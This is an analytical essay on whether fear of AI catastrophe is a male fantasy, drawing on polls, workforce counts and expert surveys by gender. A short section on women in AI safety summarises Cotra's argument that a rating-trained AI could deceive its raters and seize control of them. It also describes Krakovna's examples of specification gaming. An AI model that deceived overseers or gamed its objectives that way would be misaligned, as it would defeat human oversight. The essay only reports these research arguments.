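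The study explains AI use and takes worry as given, so it can't show directly why women worry more. But its appendix lists the gender makeup and AI use of the people who named each risk in 2024, so we can work out how many women and men named each one. For example, 1,400 people named the loss of human agency, and 50.5% of them were women. That is about 708 women, or 28% of the 2,549 women in the sample.

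| Risk named, 2024 | Women who named it | Men who named it | Weekly personal use among those women | Weekly personal use among those men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 39% | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| Erosion of creativity | 34% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 28% | 29% | 11% | 16% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 12% | 21% |
| Bias | 12% | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 14% | 33% |
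| Climate | 8% | 9% | 19% | 28% |
| All respondents | | | 15% | 20% |

Women named some harms more often and men named others. Stephany and Duszynski combine four of them (mental health, climate, privacy and jobs) into an index of perceived risk to society, from 0 to 1. The average, calculated from the study's figures, is about 0.20 for both women and men, so by this measure the amount of harm people perceive can't explain a gender gap in the study. The measure is crude, though, because it records which risks people name and not how much each one troubles them.

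The loss of human agency is the item closest to catastrophe, though the people who named it may have been thinking only of leaving decisions to software. Men and women named it about equally often, and the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points.

Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that the gender gap in AI use is much wider among people who worry about mental health. They give it as 16.8 points in the text and 19.5 in the appendix, compared with between 5 and 6 for everyone. In the appendix figures, women with this worry used AI about as much as women overall (13.9%, against 14.7%). The gap is wide because men with this worry used it far more than other men (33.4%, against 20.4%). Perhaps men who use chatbots heavily notice the effect on themselves or their friends. Only 490 people named this risk, so the gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, but even the low end is about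 twice the overall gap.

Worry about privacy fits the argument better. Women who named privacy as a worry used AI less than women in general, while men who named it used AI about as much as other men. Women and men who worried about losing agency both used AI less.

Stephany and Duszynski also trained statistical models to predict who used AI often, with separate models for women and men in three age groups. Among people aged 18 to 35, perceived risk was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both. None of the models predicted well. Given one person who used AI often and one who didn't, they correctly identified the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A predictor's rank also doesn't show whether worried people used AI less or more.

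The last part of the study examines change over time. Because the survey questioned different people each year, the researchers paired each person from 2023 with someone from 2024 who matched on age, gender, education and occupation. Among young women, the 2024 member used AI more than her 2023 match in 34% of the pairs where she was also more optimistic about its effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. The figures for young men were 38% and 22%. Only the women's difference was statistically significant, but the two were similar in size (20 points for women and 16 for men).

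Each pair consists of two different women, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one woman becomes more optimistic. A woman who is more optimistic than her match may also be more curious, or have friends who like chatbots, and either could lead her to use AI whatever she thinks of its effect on society. Using AI could also have made her more optimistic. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge these limits and don't claim to have found a cause. Following the same women for several years would at least show whether the optimism or the use came first.

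### Familiarity and use

Some people assume that women would worry less about AI if they knew more about it. Women do report knowing less. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI, and 22% of men and 15% of women were highly confident in using chatbots. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* likewise found in 2025 that women reported less knowledge of AI, less use and more anxiety. These are all self-assessments, so some of the difference may be in confidence rather than knowledge.

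A 14-point difference between men and women in having heard a lot about AI is too small to explain the whole gap in concern. To explain the 10-point gap Pew found, people who had heard a lot would have to be 10/0.14 ≈ 71 points less concerned than everyone else. If they were 20 points less concerned, familiarity would explain about 3 of the 10 points.

AI use has changed quickly enough to offer another test. Euronews (2026) still reported in February 2026 that women adopt AI tools at a rate 25% lower than men's. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans that month and found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots at least sometimes, so women's rate was only 6% lower. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 28%. The 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots, but both differences applied to men and women alike.

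The gap in ever using chatbots had therefore almost closed by the time Pew found women half as likely as men to expect AI to benefit society, so lack of contact with chatbots can't be the main reason for that difference. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the gap in use narrowed by only 8 percentage points in two years. If using a chatbot made someone 20 points less likely to be negative about AI, the gap in negative views would have shrunk by 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points, too little for a survey of 5,000 people to detect.

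Men still use chatbots more often than women (27% daily, compared with 20%), and more men say chatbots help their productivity (35%, compared with 25%). Women may be less hopeful about AI because they have benefited less from it so far. If so, their doubts about its benefits come partly from experience, and a training course wouldn't necessarily remove them.

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 to 7. The outcomes ranged from fake photos and audio clips meant to influence an election to robots that become conscious. Women were 0.27 points more concerned than men who were similar in their use of tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, views on caution and innovation, education, income, religiosity, race and party. Using an AI tool was associated with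 a similar difference, 0.26 points less concern.

That comparison may remove too much of the gap. Palm and colleagues measured caution by whether people agreed that scientists should understand every problem with AI before releasing more of it, and people who are worried about AI will tend to agree. Comparing only people who agree equally therefore hides some of the difference in worry they were trying to explain. The true gap among people with similar experience of AI is probably larger than 0.27.

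Chatbots can't have created the gap, because Pew had already found it in 2021. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, also found that men saw less risk in AI than women did.

### The white male effect

The same pattern appears with hazards unrelated to computers. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz analysed a national survey in which Americans rated 25 hazards, including nuclear waste and chemical pollution. White women saw much more risk than white men did. Non-white men and women gave similar ratings, both higher than white men's. Researchers call white men's lower ratings of many hazards the white male effect.

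Most of the effect came from the roughly 30% of white men who judged the risks to be extremely low. They were better educated, richer, more conservative, and more trusting of experts and authorities than the other respondents. The remaining white men differed little from everyone else. Since most white men didn't share the pattern, and non-white men showed no sign of it, the researchers thought power, status and trust were better explanations than biology.

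The survey had 1,275 white respondents but only 214 non-white ones. If half of the non-white respondents were women, the margin of error on a gender gap among them would be about 13 points, so the survey could have missed a gap of the size that AI polls usually find. *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reported a new national survey of about 1,200 people. White men again differed from everyone else in their ratings and in their trust in authorities, but the researchers concluded that this division was more complicated than it had first appeared.

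In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argued that people dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities that give their group its standing. They surveyed about 1,800 Americans on how much they favoured social hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over collective responsibility, and on dangers such as pollution and guns. The white men who were unusually unworried tended to favour hierarchy and individualism. White men with other values were much closer to women in how much they worried.

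Cave suggests that affluent white men have most to fear from superintelligence, because they justify their position by being clever. Applied to AI, Flynn and colleagues' results suggest instead that educated and prosperous white men fear it least. Kahan's theory could explain either pattern. These men should dismiss the danger if they see AI as the work of people like themselves, but might exaggerate it if they see AI as a rival for their status. To test the theory, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which of these applies.

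A white male effect could still exist even though Palm and colleagues found that white people were about as concerned about AI as everyone else. Their analysis assumes that the difference between white and non-white people is the same among men as among women, whereas a white male effect would make it larger among men. Suppose that white men were 0.4 points less concerned than everyone else and that nobody else differed. In a sample that is 68% white and 52% male, their method would show women as 0.68 × 0.4 ≈ 0.27 points more concerned than men, and white people as 0.52 × 0.4 ≈ 0.21 points less concerned than others. The first figure matches their result for women. The second is just within the range of their estimate for white people, which was 0.06 points less concerned, with a margin of about 0.18.

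The gender gap in their data could therefore come entirely from a white male effect, or from a gap between men and women in every racial group. Reporting results separately for white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women would largely settle which explanation is right. The difference matters for the male-fantasy claim because several of its proponents mean white men in particular.

### Scientists who know the subject

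Studies of other hazards suggest that the gender gap persists among specialists, which it should not if women saw more danger only because they knew less. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) found that women in the physical sciences judged the risks of nuclear technology to be higher than their male colleagues did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) found that among British toxicologists, whose job is to judge chemical risks, women were more likely than men to call hazards to society moderate or high. Pew also mentions a gender gap among AI experts.

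These comparisons roughly control for training but not for other differences, such as where the scientists work. A toxicologist who advises a chemical company may judge risks differently from one who works in a public hospital, and men and women may not hold those jobs in equal numbers. Even so, the scientists' answers make it hard to argue that women worry only because they don't understand the technology.

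### Why caution doesn't settle who is right

The most widely supported explanation is also the least specific, that women in North America and Britain tend to be more cautious than men about many hazards and new technologies. This difference extends to nuclear power and chemicals as well as AI, and it appeared among scientists too. It describes the gap more than it explains it, and researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from a preference for certainty, trust in authorities or cultural values. Uncertainty about the consequences matters, since the gap closed in Magistro's experiment when job gains were guaranteed. Having a job exposed to AI and being less familiar with the technology probably contribute a few points each. These effects overlap, because a woman in a clerical job may also have heard less about AI, so adding them would count some of the gap twice.

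If women worry more than men about many hazards, their greater worry about AI provides little evidence about AI in particular. Magistro and colleagues found that the gender gap on AI was about the same size as the gap on international trade, which women also view more warily. An earlier study of ten advanced economies by several of the same researchers, described by the University of Oxford, compared the gender gap on automation and AI with the gap on offshoring. Women's worry would be evidence about AI in particular only if it exceeded their worry about comparable changes. We would expect a gap no larger than the one on trade if AI were simply another uncertain economic change.

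The gap also doesn't show whether women or men judge risk better. If women rate a hazard 6 out of 10 and men rate it 5, women are closer to the truth if the correct rating is 8, and men are closer if it is 3. The gap is one point either way. Researchers can tell which group is closer only by comparing ratings with a record of deaths, which exists for smoking and road accidents but not for AI catastrophe.

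Men's lower ratings deserve no more automatic trust than women's higher ones. The calmest white men in Flynn and colleagues' survey had more faith in experts and authorities, and whether that faith helps or harms depends on whether the authorities are right. It would also be a mistake to treat those men as the neutral standard and only women's answers as needing explanation. Flynn and colleagues' results suggest that a minority of unusually unworried men may be the exception.

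If women rate most hazards higher than men do, we should expect them to rate extinction from AI higher too, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The near-equal shares in YouGov's March 2025 poll might therefore suggest that men's fear of extinction from AI is unusually high compared with their fear of other hazards. A large poll that asked the same people about nuclear war, pandemics and AI could test this.

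## Counting the men and women who build advanced AI and who warn about it

Polls of the public can't directly test the origin version of the male-fantasy claim, that masculine psychology or culture produced the catastrophe narratives. Counting the men and women who tell those narratives comes closer, but only if we also count the men and women who were in a position to tell them. Suppose 80% of AI researchers are men. If 80% of the researchers who warn of catastrophe are also men, women and men have raised the alarm at the same rate, and the male majority among those who warn reflects who went into computing. If 95% of them are men, women in the field are only about a fifth as likely as men to raise the alarm, and recruitment into computing can't fully explain the male majority.

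### Who builds advanced AI

The people who build the most capable systems at AI labs often have the job title "member of technical staff", a role that combines research with engineering. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that men made up 82% of people hired for these jobs in 2025, based on LinkedIn's analysis of its members' profiles. Across all AI roles in the United States, women made up 26% of new hires, compared with half in other occupations.

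Some AI roles are much less male. About half of data annotators are women, but the median pay for annotation is $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff. Annotators prepare data for the models and have little say in what the companies build. Including them in a count of "AI workers" therefore makes the field look more gender-balanced than the part of it that designs the systems.

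In the same LinkedIn research, women's share is 20% for heads of AI and 26% for directors of AI, according to *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026). WomenTech Network points out that the shares for particular job titles cover Americans hired in 2025, not everyone who holds the title. Women's share of the whole workforce will be different if companies have recently hired more women than they used to, or fewer.

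LinkedIn also counted people already in jobs at roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Carrier Management (2026) reports that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% elsewhere. The Persistent explains that LinkedIn calls a business an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, so the count includes many firms that will never train a leading model. It doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is more or less male than the rest. It also leaves out anyone without a LinkedIn profile, including many researchers in China.

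The gender imbalance is greater in senior jobs. Women held 13% of technology-related executive posts at AI companies. They made up 22% of executives in technology, information and media generally, according to a World Economic Forum report cited by Carrier Management.

Academic counts put women's share of the field lower than most workforce counts do. The National (2025) reports that women make up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences and 16% of the tenure-track academics who research AI, though the first figure probably comes from a count several years old. The same article cites research by the think tank Interface on nearly 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide, of whom 22% were women. UN Women's global estimate is higher, at 30% of the AI workforce, but Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026) adds that the agency estimates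 women hold only 16% of research posts. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each source defines AI work, since narrower and more technical definitions include a smaller share of women.

Whether the gender gap in AI is narrowing also depends on who is counted. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) found that the gap in AI talent had narrowed in 74 of 75 economies since 2018. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no meaningful progress in any country since 2010. The Forum used data on LinkedIn members, who can add AI skills to their profiles after a short course, while Stanford's chapter covers researchers and developers. Women's share may be rising among people who use AI at work but not among those who develop it.

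The Forum puts women's participation in technology at nearly a third, and The National cites a similar share for researchers across the sciences. Women's share of AI research is therefore lower than in either of these broader fields, by about ten percentage points or slightly more. A reasonable estimate is that women make up between 18% and 27% of the people most likely to understand how an advanced system could go wrong.

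### Who warns about it

A researcher could count the people who warn about advanced AI from the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement. Both lists give names and positions but not gender, so the researcher would have to look each person up or guess from first names. Guessing works badly for many Chinese names and for names shared by men and women, such as Sam.

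The result would still be hard to interpret. Organisers of such statements approach prominent people, such as senior professors and company founders, and most people in those jobs are men. Politicians and celebrities, including Prince Harry, also signed the superintelligence statement, and their signatures are not evidence of how male and female computer scientists judge the danger. A useful count would compare only the AI researchers on each list with equally senior researchers who didn't sign.

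Surveys of the communities where concern about AI catastrophe is common offer a rougher measure. One such community is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members fund and staff much of the work on AI safety. Jamie E and David_Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that participants in the movement's 2022 survey rated AI risk and global poverty above all other causes. In the 2024 survey, 69% of respondents were men, 26% were women, and 5% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Ten years earlier, men made up 76%.

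About 2,000 people took that survey, so chance error is small. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with looser ties to the movement were probably less likely to volunteer. Nobody has a membership list to check the answers against.

LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI catastrophe developed, is far more male. In *2022 Survey Results*, 21 of the 183 people who gave their sex were female, or 11.5%. The margin of error is about 5 points even if we treat the volunteers as a random sample. Larger surveys of the forum's readers found similar shares, 12% female in 2014 and 16% in 2016. The 2016 survey also sought out readers who had moved to related sites, which may be why it found more women.

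Not all effective altruists or LessWrong readers fear AI. Some effective altruists work on malaria, and some LessWrong readers come for essays about reasoning. Professional AI safety researchers are closer to the group of people who fear AI, but there are few of them to survey. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) describes one survey of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists, with about 375 participants in total. If half the participants were alignment researchers, and a fifth of those researchers were women, the margin of error on the share of women would be 6 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a field that is 18% female from one that is 22%.

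Training programmes for new safety researchers could provide better evidence, because they have data on who applied as well as who got in. Suppose women were 20% of those accepted. If they were also 20% of applicants, the skew would come from who was interested. If they were 35% of applicants, it would come at least partly from the selectors.

### Are the warners more male than their field?

To compare a group of warners with the field they come from, we can work out how likely a woman in the field is to join the group, relative to a man. Let *w* and *m* be the numbers of women and men among the warners, and let *f* be the share of women in the field. The relative rate is

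(*w*/*m*) ÷ (*f*/(1 − *f*))

A result of 1 means that women and men join at the same rate. If the field is 22% female, the result for LessWrong in 2022 is (21/162) ÷ (0.22/0.78) ≈ 0.46, so a woman in AI would be a little under half as likely as a man in AI to be on the forum. The table repeats the calculation for different estimates of women's share of the field.

| Women's share of the field | Effective altruism, 2024 | LessWrong, 2016 | LessWrong, 2022 |
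|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (conference authors; new members of technical staff) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 22% (AI professionals worldwide) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 27% (AI roles at AI companies) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Effective altruists are no more male than the AI field by any of the estimates. On that comparison, the movement's male majority needs no explanation beyond whatever explains computing's. LessWrong is more male than the field in every row, although in 2016 it was only slightly more male than conference authors.

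The result for effective altruism depends on the assumption that its members come from computing, but many of them studied philosophy, economics or medicine instead. If the movement drew on graduates in general and half of those were women, the relative rate would fall to about 0.4, and the movement's male majority would need explaining after all. The best comparison would be between members who work on AI and people with similar training who work on something else.

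Another question is whether women inside the movement turn away from AI in particular. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that women and non-binary respondents tended to rate climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did. These differences were small compared with those between highly engaged members and everyone else. This gives a little support to the idea that women lean towards more immediate problems, but it doesn't suggest that gender divides the movement sharply.

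LessWrong does need a further explanation, and a male taste for catastrophe is one candidate. Another is that the forum attracts programmers who enjoy arguing online, who may be more male than programmers in general. The timing slightly favours the second explanation. The forum was already 87% male in 2014, long before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, and the proportion had hardly changed by 2022. But its founders worried about AI from the beginning, so the early figures can't fully separate the effect of the forum's style from that of its subject. A comparison with equally technical forums that seldom discuss catastrophe would be a better test.

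These communities differ from AI researchers more in race than in gender. White people made up 83% of LessWrong's respondents in 2022 and 75% of effective altruists in 2024. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only 32% of the American AI experts it surveyed were white, while 50% were Asian. Crawford, Cave and DAME all blame white men in particular, and this racial difference fits their description of who warns about AI.

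It is weaker evidence for their account of the motive. Both communities grew up around English-language websites, and effective altruism also recruited at leading Western universities, while American AI departments attract students from around the world. A movement that spread through Oxford and Californian blogs would be mostly white even if its members worried about malaria, and many of them do.

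### What women and men in the field expect

Comparing experts' opinions avoids some of these difficulties, because all of the experts already work on AI. Pew Research Center listed 8,377 people in the United States who had written for or presented at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them completed its survey. Of these, 74% were men and 21% were women. Pew also surveyed the public that August, so we can compare the gender gap among experts with the gap among the public.

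| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
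| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 12% | 23% | 41% | 45% |

Women in the field are much less optimistic than their male colleagues. The gap in positive expectations is 27 points, with a margin of error of about 7, and the gap in negative expectations is 11 points, with a margin of about 6. Both gaps are wider than those among the public. Experts' answers leave more room for a gap, but that does not fully explain the difference. On the bell-curve model used earlier for the public, female and male experts differ by 0.7 standard deviations on positive effects, compared with 0.4 for the public, and by 0.4 on negative effects, compared with 0.1.

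As with the toxicologists and physical scientists, ignorance can't explain this gap. Female experts were still far more hopeful than men in the general public, so expertise, or whatever leads people to acquire it, seems to matter more than gender.

Women made up a larger share of the pessimists than of the optimists. The sample contained about 750 men and 213 women, so women were 22% of it, excluding the few respondents who answered neither "man" nor "woman". About 90 men and 49 women expected AI to have a negative effect, so women made up 35% of the pessimists. About 472 men and 77 women expected a positive effect, so women made up 14% of the optimists.

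Men therefore make up a larger share of the experts who expect AI to do good than of the field as a whole, and a smaller share of those who expect it to do harm. Anyone who distrusts predictions of catastrophe because men make them has at least as much reason to distrust predictions of abundance, which come from the same mostly male profession. DAME is consistent on this point because it mocks both alarmed and enthusiastic men.

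Some of the gap between male and female experts could reflect differences in their work. Experts at private companies were more likely than those at universities to expect a positive effect (63% to 55%). But even if every man worked at a company and every woman at a university, that difference would account for only 8 of the 27 points. Research topic may matter more. The 21 conferences included some on general machine learning and two on the ethics and fairness of AI, but Pew doesn't report the ethics researchers separately. If women are more common among them, part of the gender gap may come from differences between researchers who build AI systems and those who study their harms.

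The experts who replied may not be typical, either, since only 12% of those on the list did. Pew left the answers unweighted because nobody knows the makeup of the profession. The list also included groups such as Women in Machine Learning that meet alongside the main conferences, so the 21% may overstate women's share of AI research. Including these groups could also distort the comparison between women's and men's opinions if the women in them think differently from other women in the field.

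### Which dangers the experts mean

An expert can be pessimistic about AI without fearing extinction. Pew found that female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, the misuse of personal data and inaccurate information from AI. They were also more worried about a loss of human connection (45% to 35%), and about as worried as the men about impersonation and lost jobs. 64% of the women, compared with 31% of the men, thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences into account badly or not at all.

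These answers support critics who say that women in the field have urgent concerns about the AI already in use, but they don't show that women dismiss catastrophe. The closest question in the survey was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" over the next 20 years, which 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought extremely or very likely. Pew's report doesn't split those figures by gender, so they don't show whether men or women were more likely to expect such harm. The phrase also covers fatal accidents and autonomous weapons as well as machines that escape control.

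In a larger survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%) also came ahead of existential risk.

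The 3.4% are the people who put existential risk first. The other 97% don't necessarily think the risk is negligible. A researcher who gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of extinction might still answer "malicious use", because criminals are using AI today. So Pew's 20% for major harm and the London team's 3.4% can both be right.

The figure also depends on how the categories are drawn. In separate categories, 4.0% mentioned alignment and control and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment, both of which can be part of a catastrophe narrative. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Even the higher figure is well below the share for misuse.

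Karanam doesn't give the results by gender, but the totals still limit how much masculinity can explain. Suppose that 78% of the respondents were men, the same share as among AI professionals worldwide. Even if all 126 people who mentioned existential risk were men, they would be only about 4% of the men in the survey. The other 96% also had male brains and upbringings, but they named something else. Masculine psychology might help produce the fear in some men, but a critic would have to explain which men and why.

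A gender split of these answers would be worth publishing. With 22% women among the respondents, the margin of error on the gap would be about 1.4 points, so the survey could detect a difference as small as that between 3.8% of men and 2% of women. If women gave these answers at least as often as men, that would count against the origin version among the people best placed to judge the danger.

In the survey, about the same proportion of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk, which counts against the theory that companies spread the fear for profit. But a survey of ordinary researchers can't show what motivates a chief executive.

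### Women on both sides

Several women have made influential arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a 2022 essay on what could happen if a company trained a very capable AI by rewarding whatever behaviour people rated highly. Cotra argued that such a system would learn to earn high ratings, sometimes by deceiving the people who gave them. Once many copies of the system were at work and people could no longer check what they did, seizing control of the ratings might serve it better than honest work.

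Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has collected dozens of cases in which AI systems met the letter of a goal but defeated its purpose. In one, a program learning to play a boat-racing game scored more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. That case was harmless, but the worry is that a more powerful system could exploit a badly specified goal in ways that people couldn't reverse. Neither Cotra's argument nor Krakovna's requires a machine that enjoys domination, so the charge of projection doesn't apply to either.

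Other women reject the narrative. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had written with others about the dangers of large language models, replied with two co-authors to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI come from the people and companies that deploy it now, through exploited workers, stolen data and a flood of synthetic media. They said that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from those responsible. This is the neglect version of the claim, and it is about who causes harm rather than the gender of those who predict it.

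The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers a more technical objection. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell argued that researchers keep mistaking success at narrow tasks for a step towards general intelligence. AI systems have become much more general since then, which weakens the paper as a reason to think AGI is far away. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Her objection is about what machines can do, and a man could make the same argument. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the same side in Toronto.

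Names like these are easy to collect. If 22% of 1.6 million AI professionals are women, there are about 350,000 of them, and an opinion held by one in a thousand would have about 350 supporters. The list is also skewed towards prominent people, because journalists and conference organisers choose whom to feature and may look for a woman to balance a panel of men. Five examples are enough to refute the claim that only men fear AI catastrophe, or that only men dismiss it, but not McCorduck's impression that very few women shared the alarm of the mid-2010s. Her impression is about a rate, so testing it would require surveying women and men in the field with the same question.

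## Judging how far the evidence supports or weakens the claim

A finding supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when that hypothesis is true than when a rival is true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. To update an opinion, we multiply the odds we started with by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who thinks one hypothesis is twice as probable as its rival, and then learns of a finding with a ratio of 10 in its favour, should now think it 20 times as probable.

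### A likelihood ratio for losing control

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% of men and 83% of women agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. The 1-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points after weighting. The appeal version of the male-fantasy claim, that catastrophe narratives persuade men more than women, predicts that more men than women will agree, but its supporters haven't said how large the gap should be. Suppose one of them predicts a 10-point gap, and the rival hypothesis is no gap.

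Chance errors in a poll roughly follow a bell curve. If the true male lead is *g* points, the probability of observing a 1-point lead is proportional to exp(−(1 − *g*)²/(2 × 3.2²)), which gives

No gap: exp(−1/20.48) ≈ 0.952

Male lead of 10 points: exp(−81/20.48) ≈ 0.019

Male lead of 3 points: exp(−4/20.48) ≈ 0.823

The result favours no gap over a 10-point lead by roughly 50 to 1 (0.952/0.019), but over a 3-point lead by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.952/0.823). Someone who began by thinking a 10-point lead four times as probable as no gap should now think no gap about 12 times as probable as that lead. Someone who began with the same odds for a 3-point lead should barely change their view.

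The poll also doesn't support the view that women fear losing control of AI much more than men do. Its result is between 5 and 6 times as likely if there is no gap between the sexes as it is if the share of women with this fear is 5 points higher than the share of men.

### Why 50 to 1 is too high

The calculation assumes that a real difference between men and women would appear at full size in the results, which is unlikely when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women would have agreed with a neutral question. On the bell-curve model used for the earlier polls, men and women then differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. If leading wording raises agreement among men to 84%, the same difference puts women at about 77%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. The ratio in favour of no gap is then between 5 and 6 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

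Leading wording can also shift men's and women's answers by different amounts. If women agree more readily with a one-sided statement, the wording will hide part of any male lead. Suppose such errors are typically 3 points in either direction. Combined with chance error, they raise the standard error to √(3.2² + 3²) ≈ 4.4 points, and the ratio against the original 10-point prediction falls from 50 to about 8.

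Repeating the poll wouldn't solve the problem, because the error from the wording is the same every time. If ten pollsters asked the same question and all found a 1-point lead, averaging their results would reduce only the chance error. The standard error would shrink only to √(3.2²/10 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points, and the ten polls together would give a ratio of about 54 to 1. Treating them as independent tests would mean multiplying ten ratios of 50, which wrongly gives nearly 100 million billion to 1.

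For the same reason, the institute's three statements about control aren't three separate tests, because the same people answered all of them in the same agree-or-disagree format. YouGov's March 2025 question about extinction is a better second test, since a different pollster asked different people and used a scale of concern. Women led by 1 point on that question, with a standard error of about 4. That result favours no gap over a 10-point male lead by about 40 to 1, but over a 3-point male lead by only 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the two polls' ratios still gives less than 2 to 1 against a 3-point male lead. Both polls also used opt-in panels, so any flaw in how such panels recruit men and women could affect both.

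### Findings for and against each version

We can't do a calculation for most of the other findings, but we can ask how probable each would be if a version of the claim were true and if it were false. The weights in the table are judgments.

| Version | Finding | If the version is true | If it is false | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Most prominent warners are men | Almost certain | Unlikely | Strong support |
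| Origin | LessWrong is more male than AI research | Likely | Quite likely, as the forum's style may put women off | Weak support |
| Origin | Female AI experts expect more harm than male ones | Possible, as they worry more about bias | Likely | Slight evidence against |
| Appeal | Men and women are about equally concerned about extinction | Unlikely if men's lead is large, likely if it is small | Likely | Strong against a large lead, weak against a small one |
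| Neglect | Women rank present harms above extinction | Likely | Equally likely, as men do too | None |
| Falsity | Women are warier of AI in general | Likely | Equally likely | None |

### Mistakes of inference

Women's worry about AI is weak evidence that the danger is real, although people who reject the male-fantasy claim sometimes argue that it shows this. Women are warier than men of many hazards, so they would probably be warier of AI whether or not it was dangerous. Suppose the probability of finding them warier is 95% if the danger is real and 90% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, which would move someone from 50% confidence that the danger is real to 51%.

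Women are also warier than men of data centres, but their reasons may have nothing to do with catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% of women and 51% of men would rather keep new data centres out of their communities than allow them without regulating AI. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Americans who organise against data centres are protesting about water, electricity bills and noise.

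YouGov found that women and men both put extinction last among their worries about AI, so women's ranking doesn't show that the idea appeals especially to men. Critics are therefore wrong to say that women's worries about other harms confirm the claim.

A mostly male community doesn't necessarily have masculine arguments. The New Statesman called the effective altruism movement "largely male" just before setting out the movement's reasoning, which is that even a small chance of losing all future generations outweighs every other concern. A reader can object that the chance is too small to estimate, or that people who may never exist shouldn't count for so much. Both are good objections whether most effective altruists are men or women.

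In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast since 2018. They then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values.

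Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Some optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that might lead it to cause existential harm because people, not evolution, design it. Their argument restates Pinker's point about projection as a claim about machines.

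Koçak and colleagues analysed what podcast guests said, not why they believed it, so guests who made technical arguments could still have had masculine motives. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and people who disagree about values may not say so in an interview. But anyone who wants to know whether AI will improve gradually has to study AI, whatever the motives of the people who argue about it.

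### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief as false because of where it came from. A reading from a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees is no evidence of whether the day is hot or cold. Similarly, if men would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is no evidence either way. We would then have to look at the other evidence, which might still point to danger.

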